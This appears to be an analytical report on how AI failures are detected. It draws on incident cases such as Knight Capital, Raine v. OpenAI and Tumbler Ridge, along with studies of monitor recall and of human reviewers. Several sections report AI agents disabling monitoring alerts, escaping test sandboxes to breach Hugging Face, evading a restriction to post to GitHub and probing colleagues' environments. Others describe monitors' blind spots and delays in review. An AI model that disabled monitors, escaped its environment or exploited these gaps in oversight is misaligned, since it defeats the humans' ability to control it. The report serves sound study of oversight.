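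A second control at Equifax had failed earlier. After a public warning about the flaw in March 2017, the company scanned its systems for vulnerable software, but the scan did not find the affected server. The empty scan and the lack of alerts from the traffic monitor were both reassuring, but they could not corroborate each other because neither control was examining the place where the problem was. Equifax later told the Government Accountability Office that it had adopted new ways to find and fix vulnerable software and to monitor its network.

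An AI system may also interfere with a control directly. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents doing internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off monitoring alerts.

### Unreviewed alert

Public examples of alerts that nobody read are harder to find, and the best known doesn't fit the category perfectly. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30 am, customers' orders activated old code on that server, which sent millions of unintended orders.

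Starting at about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff. The emails identified the trading system and mentioned an error involving the old code. The SEC concluded that they gave Knight a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem before trading began, almost an hour and a half after the first email.

The SEC also found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and that staff did not generally review them when they arrived. This makes the failure hard to classify. The emails went to people, unlike the log line in Wu's system that nobody read, and they arrived in time, so the failure could be called an "unreviewed alert." But if no one had the job of reading them, Knight had a monitor that sent email rather than a full detection control, and the failure could also be called an "absent control." The repair would be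 much the same under either label. Knight would need to decide which of these messages mattered and give someone the job of responding to them before the market opened.

Knight had other gaps that day, including an absent control and a response failure. Its main tool for monitoring trading positions relied on people watching a screen and did not send automated alerts about the firm's financial exposure. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

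The facts in Raine v. OpenAI are in dispute. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone who could help.

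OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In its reply to the court in November 2025, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by bypassing its safety measures. It also said that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively.

The alleged figures, even if correct, do not show which kind of gap this was. If the software queued his messages for staff and nobody opened them, they were unreviewed alerts. If it only stored a score beside each message, the scores were telemetry, and the control was absent because nothing turned them into an alert. OpenAI's public statements make the second explanation seem more likely. In a post on the day of the lawsuit, the company described sending conversations to human reviewers when users seemed to be planning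 to harm others, but described no equivalent process for users at risk of harming themselves.

The rising number of flags matters more here than any one score. A person reviewing a single message might reasonably have judged it ambiguous, while a rule that counted each account's flags over several weeks would have shown the trend. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which work only if a parent and child have linked their accounts. If the system detects possible signs of acute distress in the teenager's account, a small team reviews the case and may notify the parents.

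Anthropic has described a problem in its own training process that may also have involved unread alerts. Its models learn partly by practising on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, known as training environments, some of which mistakenly reward cheating. Automated monitors flag the faulty ones, and a person then has to decide what to do about each. By spring 2026, Anthropic says, it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. It does not say how many flags were waiting or for how long, so it is unclear whether reviewers left them unopened or read them but ran out of time for repairs.

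In response, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month from April while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

A monitor can also make an unread alert less dangerous. The Indian Express describes a METR design in which one AI system checks each of an agent's proposed actions. If an action looks potentially harmful, the monitor pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a person. METR lists several ways this can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or evade it, or a reviewer may clear it by mistake. The list does not include unread alerts. Unlike Knight's emails, an unread alert in this design keeps the agent waiting.

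### Response failure, for contrast

The reviewers of Anthropic's training environments also examined some environments that the monitors had correctly flagged, dismissed the flags as false positives, and left the environments in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the monitors more precise.

OpenAI faced a harder decision about an account it banned in June 2025. Its automated tools and human investigators had identified the account for use connected with violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed its earlier decision after the killings, and the Wall Street Journal reported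 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to contact the police.

Detection initially worked in this case. A monitor flagged the conversations, people read them, and the company closed the account. But the warning never reached the people who could have investigated the danger outside ChatGPT.

This was a response failure because the threshold for contacting the police was part of the response, and OpenAI has since accepted that it was too narrow. The employees were not necessarily careless. They applied a written threshold, and a company has good reasons not to report people to the police for everything they type. It is also impossible to tell from public information whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February 2026, OpenAI promised more flexible criteria for contacting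 the police and a direct line to them, and said it would have reported the account under its new rules.

The case also involved a detection gap. After the ban, the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. The company had a system meant to identify banned users who returned, so this part of the case looks like a control that failed to trigger. OpenAI promised to improve that system too.

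### What case reports leave out

Every case described here became public because someone found it and someone disclosed it. Anthropic's January incident almost went unnoticed, because staff came across the transcripts only by chance. Similar failures may remain undiscovered at companies that have never searched their records.

Any list of cases from 2026 is provisional because OpenAI is still searching its records. According to The Indian Express, it is using AI to help examine 50 petabytes of data about its agents' activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have taken unauthorised actions involving them.

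More cases go uncounted because companies do not disclose them. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. His own tally is more than 80. He does not explain how he chose what to count, and his company has a commercial interest in the problem, so the larger number only roughly indicates how much the official disclosures omit.

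Companies that search harder may also look worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that very few developers could search on that scale. A company that never reviews its old transcripts has nothing to report. The number of cases here therefore doesn't show that Anthropic monitors its models less well than companies that have disclosed nothing.

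The public record may also be skewed towards some kinds of gap. Companies that voluntarily described their own failures mostly reported missing controls or tests that were not sensitive enough, and could announce a new control as the remedy. The details about unread warnings at Knight came from a regulator, and the claims about flagged messages in the Raine case came from a lawsuit. An unread alert is awkward to admit because it shows that the organisation already had the information, which could also increase its legal liability. Anthropic's admission that its reviewers wrongly dismissed valid flags is one exception. Still, unreviewed alerts are probably more common than their small share of published cases suggests.

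## How often internal monitoring catches AI failures

Published cases show how monitoring can fail, but not how often. Measuring the rate requires a large set of failures and a record of who noticed each one first. Two studies come close to having this data, and their results seem to conflict. Operators' own monitoring found 5% of the failures in a public database of AI incidents, while monitors found about 62% of those in Microsoft's internal records for its generative AI services.

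### Incidents that became public

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them (5.0%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

The main bias is that an incident can enter the database only if someone outside the company hears about it. A company whose monitor catches a fault, and whose engineers fix it within hours, has little reason to tell anyone. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the share of incidents found by outsiders. Coverage also depends on who submits reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database accepts submissions from the public and has a leaderboard to encourage them.

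Mumtaz and colleagues removed almost two-thirds of the database's 1,365 records, including cases of malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. This may have excluded some of internal monitoring's best-known successes, because AI companies actively look for misuse and sometimes publish what they find. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list one such case from the same database, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic itself detected and disrupted.

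It is also hard to tell from public reports who noticed a failure first. OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before any newspaper wrote about it, but a reader of only the early news coverage could easily have credited the journalists. Mumtaz and colleagues used the database's fields and automated searches of the report texts, and have not yet compared the results with expert judgements.

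The paper puts more weight on its result about the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. By the paper's scoring, 87.5% of the incidents that internal monitoring detected showed at least partial compliance with this duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because the scoring used how each incident was discovered as part of the evidence of compliance. An incident that monitoring had caught was therefore likely to score well whatever else the company did. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

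The paper's more informative figure may be the 9.4% of incidents, or about 45, whose reports contained some evidence of continuous monitoring. Even if those 45 include all 24 that monitoring detected, that leaves about 21 in which the operator seems to have had monitoring but an outsider found the failure. In those cases, a control may have failed to trigger or an alert may have gone unread. Some of the 21 may not belong in this group, since a keyword search can pick up monitoring that a company promised only after the incident. The paper's conclusion that the other 90.6% lacked monitoring systems goes too far, because a news story may not mention a system that existed.

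### Incidents that staff logged

Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, which leaves about 62% detected by monitors. They searched hundreds of thousands of tickets from June 2020 to February 2024 for those that belonged to a generative AI service or had words such as "GPT" in the title, and excluded incidents that were still open.

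Most of these incidents had relatively low impact, and many would never have made the news. In the smaller set of severe incidents that the researchers studied closely, 49.8% were performance problems, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model. Ordinary server monitoring is good at detecting slow responses and failed deployments. The 62% is therefore better evidence of how well Microsoft detected service problems than of how well it detected bad answers.

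*X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) explains that Microsoft labels an incident "customer-reported" when either an outside customer or one of its own engineers raises it. The 38.3% is therefore a fair measure of how often monitors did not detect an incident first, but it is not the share that outside customers found.

The monitors' share may be slightly too high, since the false alarm rate was 11.0% for the AI services, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. If 11% of the logged incidents were false alarms and monitors raised all of them, people reported about 43% of the real incidents. The study's data are also more than two and a half years old and come from one company with unusually mature tools for ordinary cloud software.

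Human detection also seems to slow repair. Incidents in the AI services took about 70% longer to mitigate than those in other services. Chen and colleagues link this partly to human-written reports, which often reach the wrong team first, but the difference could equally come from newer and less familiar software.

Neither study shows which kind of gap let each failure through. *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, the earlier Microsoft study, does sort its cases by cause. More than 40% had no relevant monitor, and about 30% involved faulty logic or missing data. But it covers only ordinary cloud incidents that led to a repair of the monitoring. The two samples are too different to justify multiplying the figures (40% of 38.3%) and concluding that about 15% of AI incidents had no monitor.

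### How 5% and 60% can both be true

Suppose a group of companies logs 10,000 failures, 6,000 of which monitors found first. Failures that monitors catch early rarely become public, while those that customers discover sometimes do.

| | Monitors found first | People found first | Monitors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the companies' records | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Failures that also reach a public database | 6 | 114 | 5% |

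In this example, one in 1,000 of the failures that monitors found reaches the public database, compared with about one in 35 of those that people found first. This difference of about 28 times is plausible if monitors usually catch a fault before it harms anyone. The two shares can differ this much without anyone having made a mistake or hidden anything.

Publicity alone probably doesn't explain the real gap, because the two sources also contain different kinds of failure. A public database collects harms such as discrimination or injury, which may leave no trace in server measurements. In a smaller collection of 36 verifiable public incidents, Bajaj found that detection varied with the kind of failure. Nineteen incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that they surfaced only weeks or months later. None of the infrastructure failures were silent, but all five failures in one other class were.

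Bajaj's collection has the same bias towards incidents that became public. It is also biased towards serious incidents, with 83% of critical or high severity. Bajaj argues that the 53% figure is robust because adding 14 invented incidents changes it only to 52%. This is weak support because the result depends on how many of the invented incidents Bajaj made silent.

For a company comparing itself with others, Microsoft's figure is the better guide to outages and failed deployments. The database is more relevant to harms to outsiders, although its 5% figure almost certainly underestimates how often monitoring catches them.

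### Seventy days to disclosure

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contains 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to a company's disclosure was 70 days.

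The 70 days include both the time to detect the incident and the time the company then spent investigating, fixing the flaw, informing the people affected and deciding what to publish. A company that noticed an incident on the first day and took ten weeks to repair it would have the same 70 days as one that noticed on day 69 and published the next day. The first would need faster repairs or earlier disclosure, and the second would need better monitoring.

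Detection took up most of the time between incident and publication for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and for Anthropic's break-ins dating from April, since each company published within a week of recognising what had happened. But both companies were under unusual pressure to publish quickly, so the other incidents in the ledger may not follow the same pattern.

An incident can't be disclosed before someone notices it, so the median disclosure time of 70 days means that at least half of the incidents in the ledger were noticed within 70 days. This applies only to incidents that companies have already disclosed. An incident from September 2026 can be in the ledger only if the agent's operator published quickly. Slower disclosures from that month are still to come, so the median for recent incidents will probably rise.

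Manifold would need to know when each operator first learned of the problem to separate detection from disclosure, and companies may not provide that information. Only 24% of the incidents had a fully disclosed root cause, and only 12% came with the exact model and version, according to IT Brew.

### What reporting rules would leave out

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the counts depend less on what companies choose to publish. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". These counts would still omit any failure that does not meet the legal definition.

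Gomez and colleagues looked for such omissions using their own framework of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The criteria draw on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as health and finance. They applied the framework to ten incidents and then compared their findings with the two laws, so the results for individual incidents come from their framework, not the official criteria. They escalated five incidents, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three.

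The clearest gap concerns harm that accumulates across many small cases. At one point, people were using the Grok chatbot to create about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three on their five-level severity scale, below the level four needed to escalate it for severity. Their framework caught the problem because it groups incidents with a shared cause and assesses them together. European rules for financial firms treat related computer failures similarly, but SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding cases up.

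The paper isn't entirely consistent about this result. It says that the grouped images passed the severity test, but also that they did not reach level four in any single category of harm. Grouping cases may therefore not be enough if the severity scale has no good way to score distress or loss of dignity.

Some harm has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. A rule requiring a report whenever such users exist would apply every week, while a rule requiring a report only after a distinct event might never apply. They suggest setting a tolerance and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. This seems sensible, but a high, steady rate would never trigger a report, so someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

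Both laws also mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the model. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which can be reportable before it causes any harm.

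Other thresholds are hard to apply, or high enough that harmful incidents can fall below them. The EU Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't identify such a breach directly from its logs. For some incidents, SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyberattack causing psychological harm to thousands of people could fall below both figures.

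Their framework excluded three incidents. One appears to be the Tumbler Ridge case, excluded because OpenAI's system was a possible source of warning and not a cause of the attack. The framework also omits how long an incident took to detect, because detection time is treated as a property of the monitoring and not of the incident. A register built on this framework could therefore record harm well but be of little use for studying why nobody stopped the harm sooner.

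Ten incidents chosen to cover different risks can show that such gaps exist, but not how many cases fall into them. Classifying the incidents also required judgement, and other assessors might have classified them differently.

### What operators say about their own monitoring

Surveys can reveal problems that never become public. *State of Production Reliability Report* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people who run software systems of all kinds, not only AI. Of the organisations surveyed, 78% had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired, and 44% had suffered an outage in the past year that they linked to an ignored or suppressed alert. NeuBird, the company behind the survey, sells an AI agent for managing incidents, so it has an interest in making existing monitoring look inadequate.

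The 78% may be less bad than it sounds. If an organisation's monitors missed only 1.5% of incidents, it would still have a 78% chance of missing at least one in 100, assuming the misses are independent. Whether an organisation has missed at least one incident therefore depends mostly on how many incidents it has had.

The 44% is some of the only evidence on how common ignored alerts are, and it suggests that they are far from rare. But the question combines unread alerts, response failures and suppressed alerts. Comparing the figure with the 78% also doesn't show which kind of gap is more common, because one outage may involve both.

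Srivastava also reports that customers discover almost 40% of incidents before the engineering team does. In Microsoft's ordinary cloud services, customers and engineers together reported only 13.7% of incidents. Microsoft may have better monitoring than most companies, but the methods also differ. Microsoft's figure comes from tickets, while survey respondents may remember embarrassing incidents more readily than the many that a monitor caught without fuss. Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. In the NeuBird survey, 57% of top executives called their organisation's written response instructions comprehensive and widely used, but only 34% of practitioners agreed.

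A survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance gives another reason to distrust operators' assessments of their own coverage. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running on their systems, although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half had both unknown agents and high confidence. Token Security, which sells products for controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey. Respondents could report only the unknown agents they had since discovered, so the 82% may be an undercount.

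### What reviews of the field have counted

Naveed and colleagues counted how many of their 94 sources mentioned each difficulty with monitoring machine-learning systems. The most common was finding the root cause, mentioned in 31 sources, followed by organisational and skill gaps, in 30. They also counted how many sources offered at least a partial remedy for each difficulty, and the two counts often differ widely.

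| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Trade-offs, such as coverage against cost | 19 | 9 |
| No timely record of the correct answer | 15 | 8 |
| Noisy alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling real changes in data from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to understand or act on | 8 | 30 |

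Tool builders have focused mostly on problems that software can solve. They have given much less attention to unclear ownership, which contributed to several of the failures described earlier and which a better detector would not have fixed. The third row also matters for measurement, because an operator that doesn't learn which answers were wrong cannot calculate its recall.

These counts measure how often people write about each problem, which may differ from how often it occurs in practice. The sources include 39 websites for monitoring tools, and vendors are more likely to mention problems that their products address. There is less evidence from practitioners, but it is more direct. It includes eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720.

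There is also little proof that the remedies work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests on live systems. All but three of the 45 are outside the academic literature. Many are product pages that cite how many customers they have or how much data they process. Those figures show that people use a tool but not that it catches failures.

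Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reached a similar conclusion from 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as fairness and safety into practice. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The two reviewers initially agreed on which full papers to include only slightly more often than chance would predict, so another team might have chosen a rather different set.

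### Failures that nobody has found

None of these datasets counts undiscovered failures. In the example of 10,000 logged failures, monitors found 60%. If another 5,000 went unnoticed, monitors found only 40% of the total, and if another 50,000 went unnoticed, they found 10%. The companies' records would be the same in each case.

Microsoft's 62% is therefore best treated as an upper limit for the services it covers, because it excludes undiscovered failures, which the monitors did not bring to anyone's attention. The 5% from the public database could be too high or too low. The database leaves out many failures that monitors caught, which lowers the figure, and undiscovered failures, which raises it.

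A company can appear to perform better by collecting fewer human reports. If the companies in the example closed a complaints desk that had supplied 2,000 of the 4,000 human reports, and nobody else noticed those failures, the monitors' share would rise from 60% to 75%. An operator that tracks this share should also track the number of human reports and investigate any sudden drop.

Failures that happen to do no harm are especially easy to miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields systematically record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. An operator could estimate how many failures went undiscovered by having people check a random sample of unflagged activity, but neither of the two main counts included such a check.

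## How monitors and human reviewers perform when tested

Unlike incident counts, a test can show how many failures a monitor misses, provided the testers already know where the failures are. AI companies have published few such tests of their monitors, while psychologists and computer scientists have published many more such tests of human reviewers.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from its monitoring of internal coding agents, which write and run code for its staff. The monitor is an AI model that reads the agents' reasoning and actions, with a target of reviewing each session within 30 minutes. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the top severity level.

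These figures suggest that false alarms were rare. If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one of every 20,000, or about seven a day. Even if every alert was false, the false positive rate at that level was only about 0.005%, and a small team could have read them all.

Alert counts are almost no guide to recall, the share of real failures a monitor catches. If a monitor raised 1,000 alerts and all were real failures, there were about 1,100 failures in total if it caught 90% of them, but 10,000 if it caught 10%. A lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised a severe failure. With 50% recall, it would miss all four of four independent severe failures one time in 16.

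Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions can still leave many failures undetected. If reviewers read 3,000 of these sessions and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Across 20 million unflagged sessions, a rate just under that would mean nearly 20,000 failures.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring well beyond coding. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and whole sequence of work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

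By late October the system had four layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends the later layers a random 5% of the activity that the first layer passes as harmless. If the later layers find three real failures in that sample, about 60 probably got past the first layer. The estimate leaves out failures that the later layers also miss. It also doesn't apply to the largest training runs or to internal coding, which skip the first layer and go straight to an AI reviewer.

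That reviewer normally reads an agent's work at the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts starts only when the monitoring detects something. An agent that worked for three hours before a review could do harm for all three hours without OpenAI missing its target. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an alert could come an hour after the failure began if the check and then the alert each came at the 30-minute limit.

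### Replays of past failures

OpenAI has also tested its new monitoring on the Hugging Face incident. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitors it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a result from October in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

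It isn't clear which escape this refers to. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have given much more than 30 hours' warning. OpenAI may be counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its test environment got around the network controls. If so, the result doesn't show whether the monitors would have noticed the almost two days of internet access before that.

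Either way, staff would have had time to act. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. But replaying records through a monitor does not test how people would respond to the alert, and on 27 June, responders traced an alert to these same hacking tests and let them continue.

The replay also uses a failure that OpenAI had already studied when it expanded its monitoring. OpenAI says its retrospective reviews got better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", but does not say whether the same work improved the monitors in the replay. A more convincing test would freeze the monitor's settings and then run it on incidents its designers have not seen, such as any OpenAI finds as it continues to search its old records.

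The other missing figure is the false positive rate. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would also have caught the Hugging Face incident. False alarms are especially hard to avoid in hacking tests because the agents are supposed to find and exploit security flaws. The replay would be much more informative if OpenAI also reported how often the same monitor paged staff about agents that stayed within bounds.

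OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) claims more broadly that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. These safeguards include classifiers that, according to the technical report, would have flagged the agents' answers in the hacking test as unsafe. But the agents were assigned to produce such answers, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged well-behaved agents too. The safeguards may therefore have prevented the incident, but mainly by stopping the test itself.

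OpenAI also tested a separate AI reviewer that checks certain risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer would have interrupted harmless work.

The alert that OpenAI's monitor raised within 15 minutes, mentioned earlier, is better evidence because OpenAI could not have tuned the monitor on that event beforehand. Business Today reports that the alert came in September, after a model in training used a fault in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. However, one success cannot show how often the monitor catches such events.

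### Rerunning a model that had misbehaved

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different kind of replay. Earlier that year, OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. After an hour of trying, the model found a flaw in its restricted environment and also published the results on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session, reasoning that a series of acceptable-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve.

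OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no numbers for either result.

In this kind of test the model generates new actions, so it may not repeat its earlier mistake. OpenAI attributes this in a footnote to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original conditions. The monitor can intervene during the test, which it can't do with old records, but two versions of the monitor may face different behaviour, which makes a small comparison unreliable.

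The "low-severity" label also deserves some caution. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. Both cases did little harm partly because the attempts failed, so someone assessing the monitor should also ask what would have happened if they had succeeded.

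The first version of these safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt staff less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken them, but it does not report repeating the test on the adjusted version. It also says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It published that statement on 20 July, the same day it linked the Hugging Face break-in to agents in tests that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover.

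None of these results gives an outsider a recall or false positive rate. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions.

### People miss more when failures are rare

The person who reviews a flag can also get it wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

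Experience does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. If *H* is the person's recall and *F* their false positive rate, then:

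sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer reports 93% of targets and wrongly reports 15% of harmless items. The reviewer's sensitivity is then about 2.5 and the criterion is about −0.2. If targets become rare and the reviewer reports only 70% of them, with the same sensitivity, the share of harmless items wrongly reported falls to about 2.3% and the criterion rises to about 0.7. The reviewer can distinguish targets from harmless items as well as before, but requires more evidence before reporting an item.

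Most of the research finds this kind of shift. It makes sense for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Among 1,000 items with ten real targets, the reviewer would make about 149 mistakes under the first criterion and 26 under the second. But missed targets would rise from fewer than one to three, which is worse overall if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. Shorter shifts may help someone whose attention has drifted, but not someone who is alert and applies too strict a criterion, demanding too much evidence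 before reporting a target.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people after each whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Adding known targets to real work isn't a sure remedy either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did no better than having two people read each scan.

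The prevalence of real failures among the alerts a reviewer sees is the monitor's precision. In the earlier example of a million daily sessions, only 0.9% of alerts were real, close to the lowest prevalence in Wolfe's experiment. More precise alerts could therefore leave reviewers fewer to read and make them more willing to believe the real ones.

### People ignore alarms that are usually false

People in the search experiments had to look at every image, but someone with a queue of alerts can leave them unopened. Bliss and colleagues tested this choice in a laboratory in 1995 by giving people alarms of differing reliability while they worked on another task. Most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they answered roughly a quarter.

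Answering alarms only as often as they are true is a poor strategy for almost any purpose. If a quarter of alarms are true and people can't tell which, those who answer a quarter of them will respond to only a quarter of the real ones. They would also be right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a failure should answer every alarm.

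Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in intensive care over 31 days. Of the roughly 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Busy periods may explain part of the delay, since they can bring more alarms and leave less time to answer them.

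Bedside alarms sound in the room, and a nurse can often judge one by glancing at the patient. An alert about an AI agent may take much longer to check, which gives people more reason to put it off, but the alert stays in the queue until someone deals with it.

### How well people check AI agents' work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

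Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice faults in an agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

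Participants readily noticed the faults that the check exposed. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Programming skill made some difference. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by fault, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Any recall figure for human reviewers therefore depends heavily on which failures the researchers chose.

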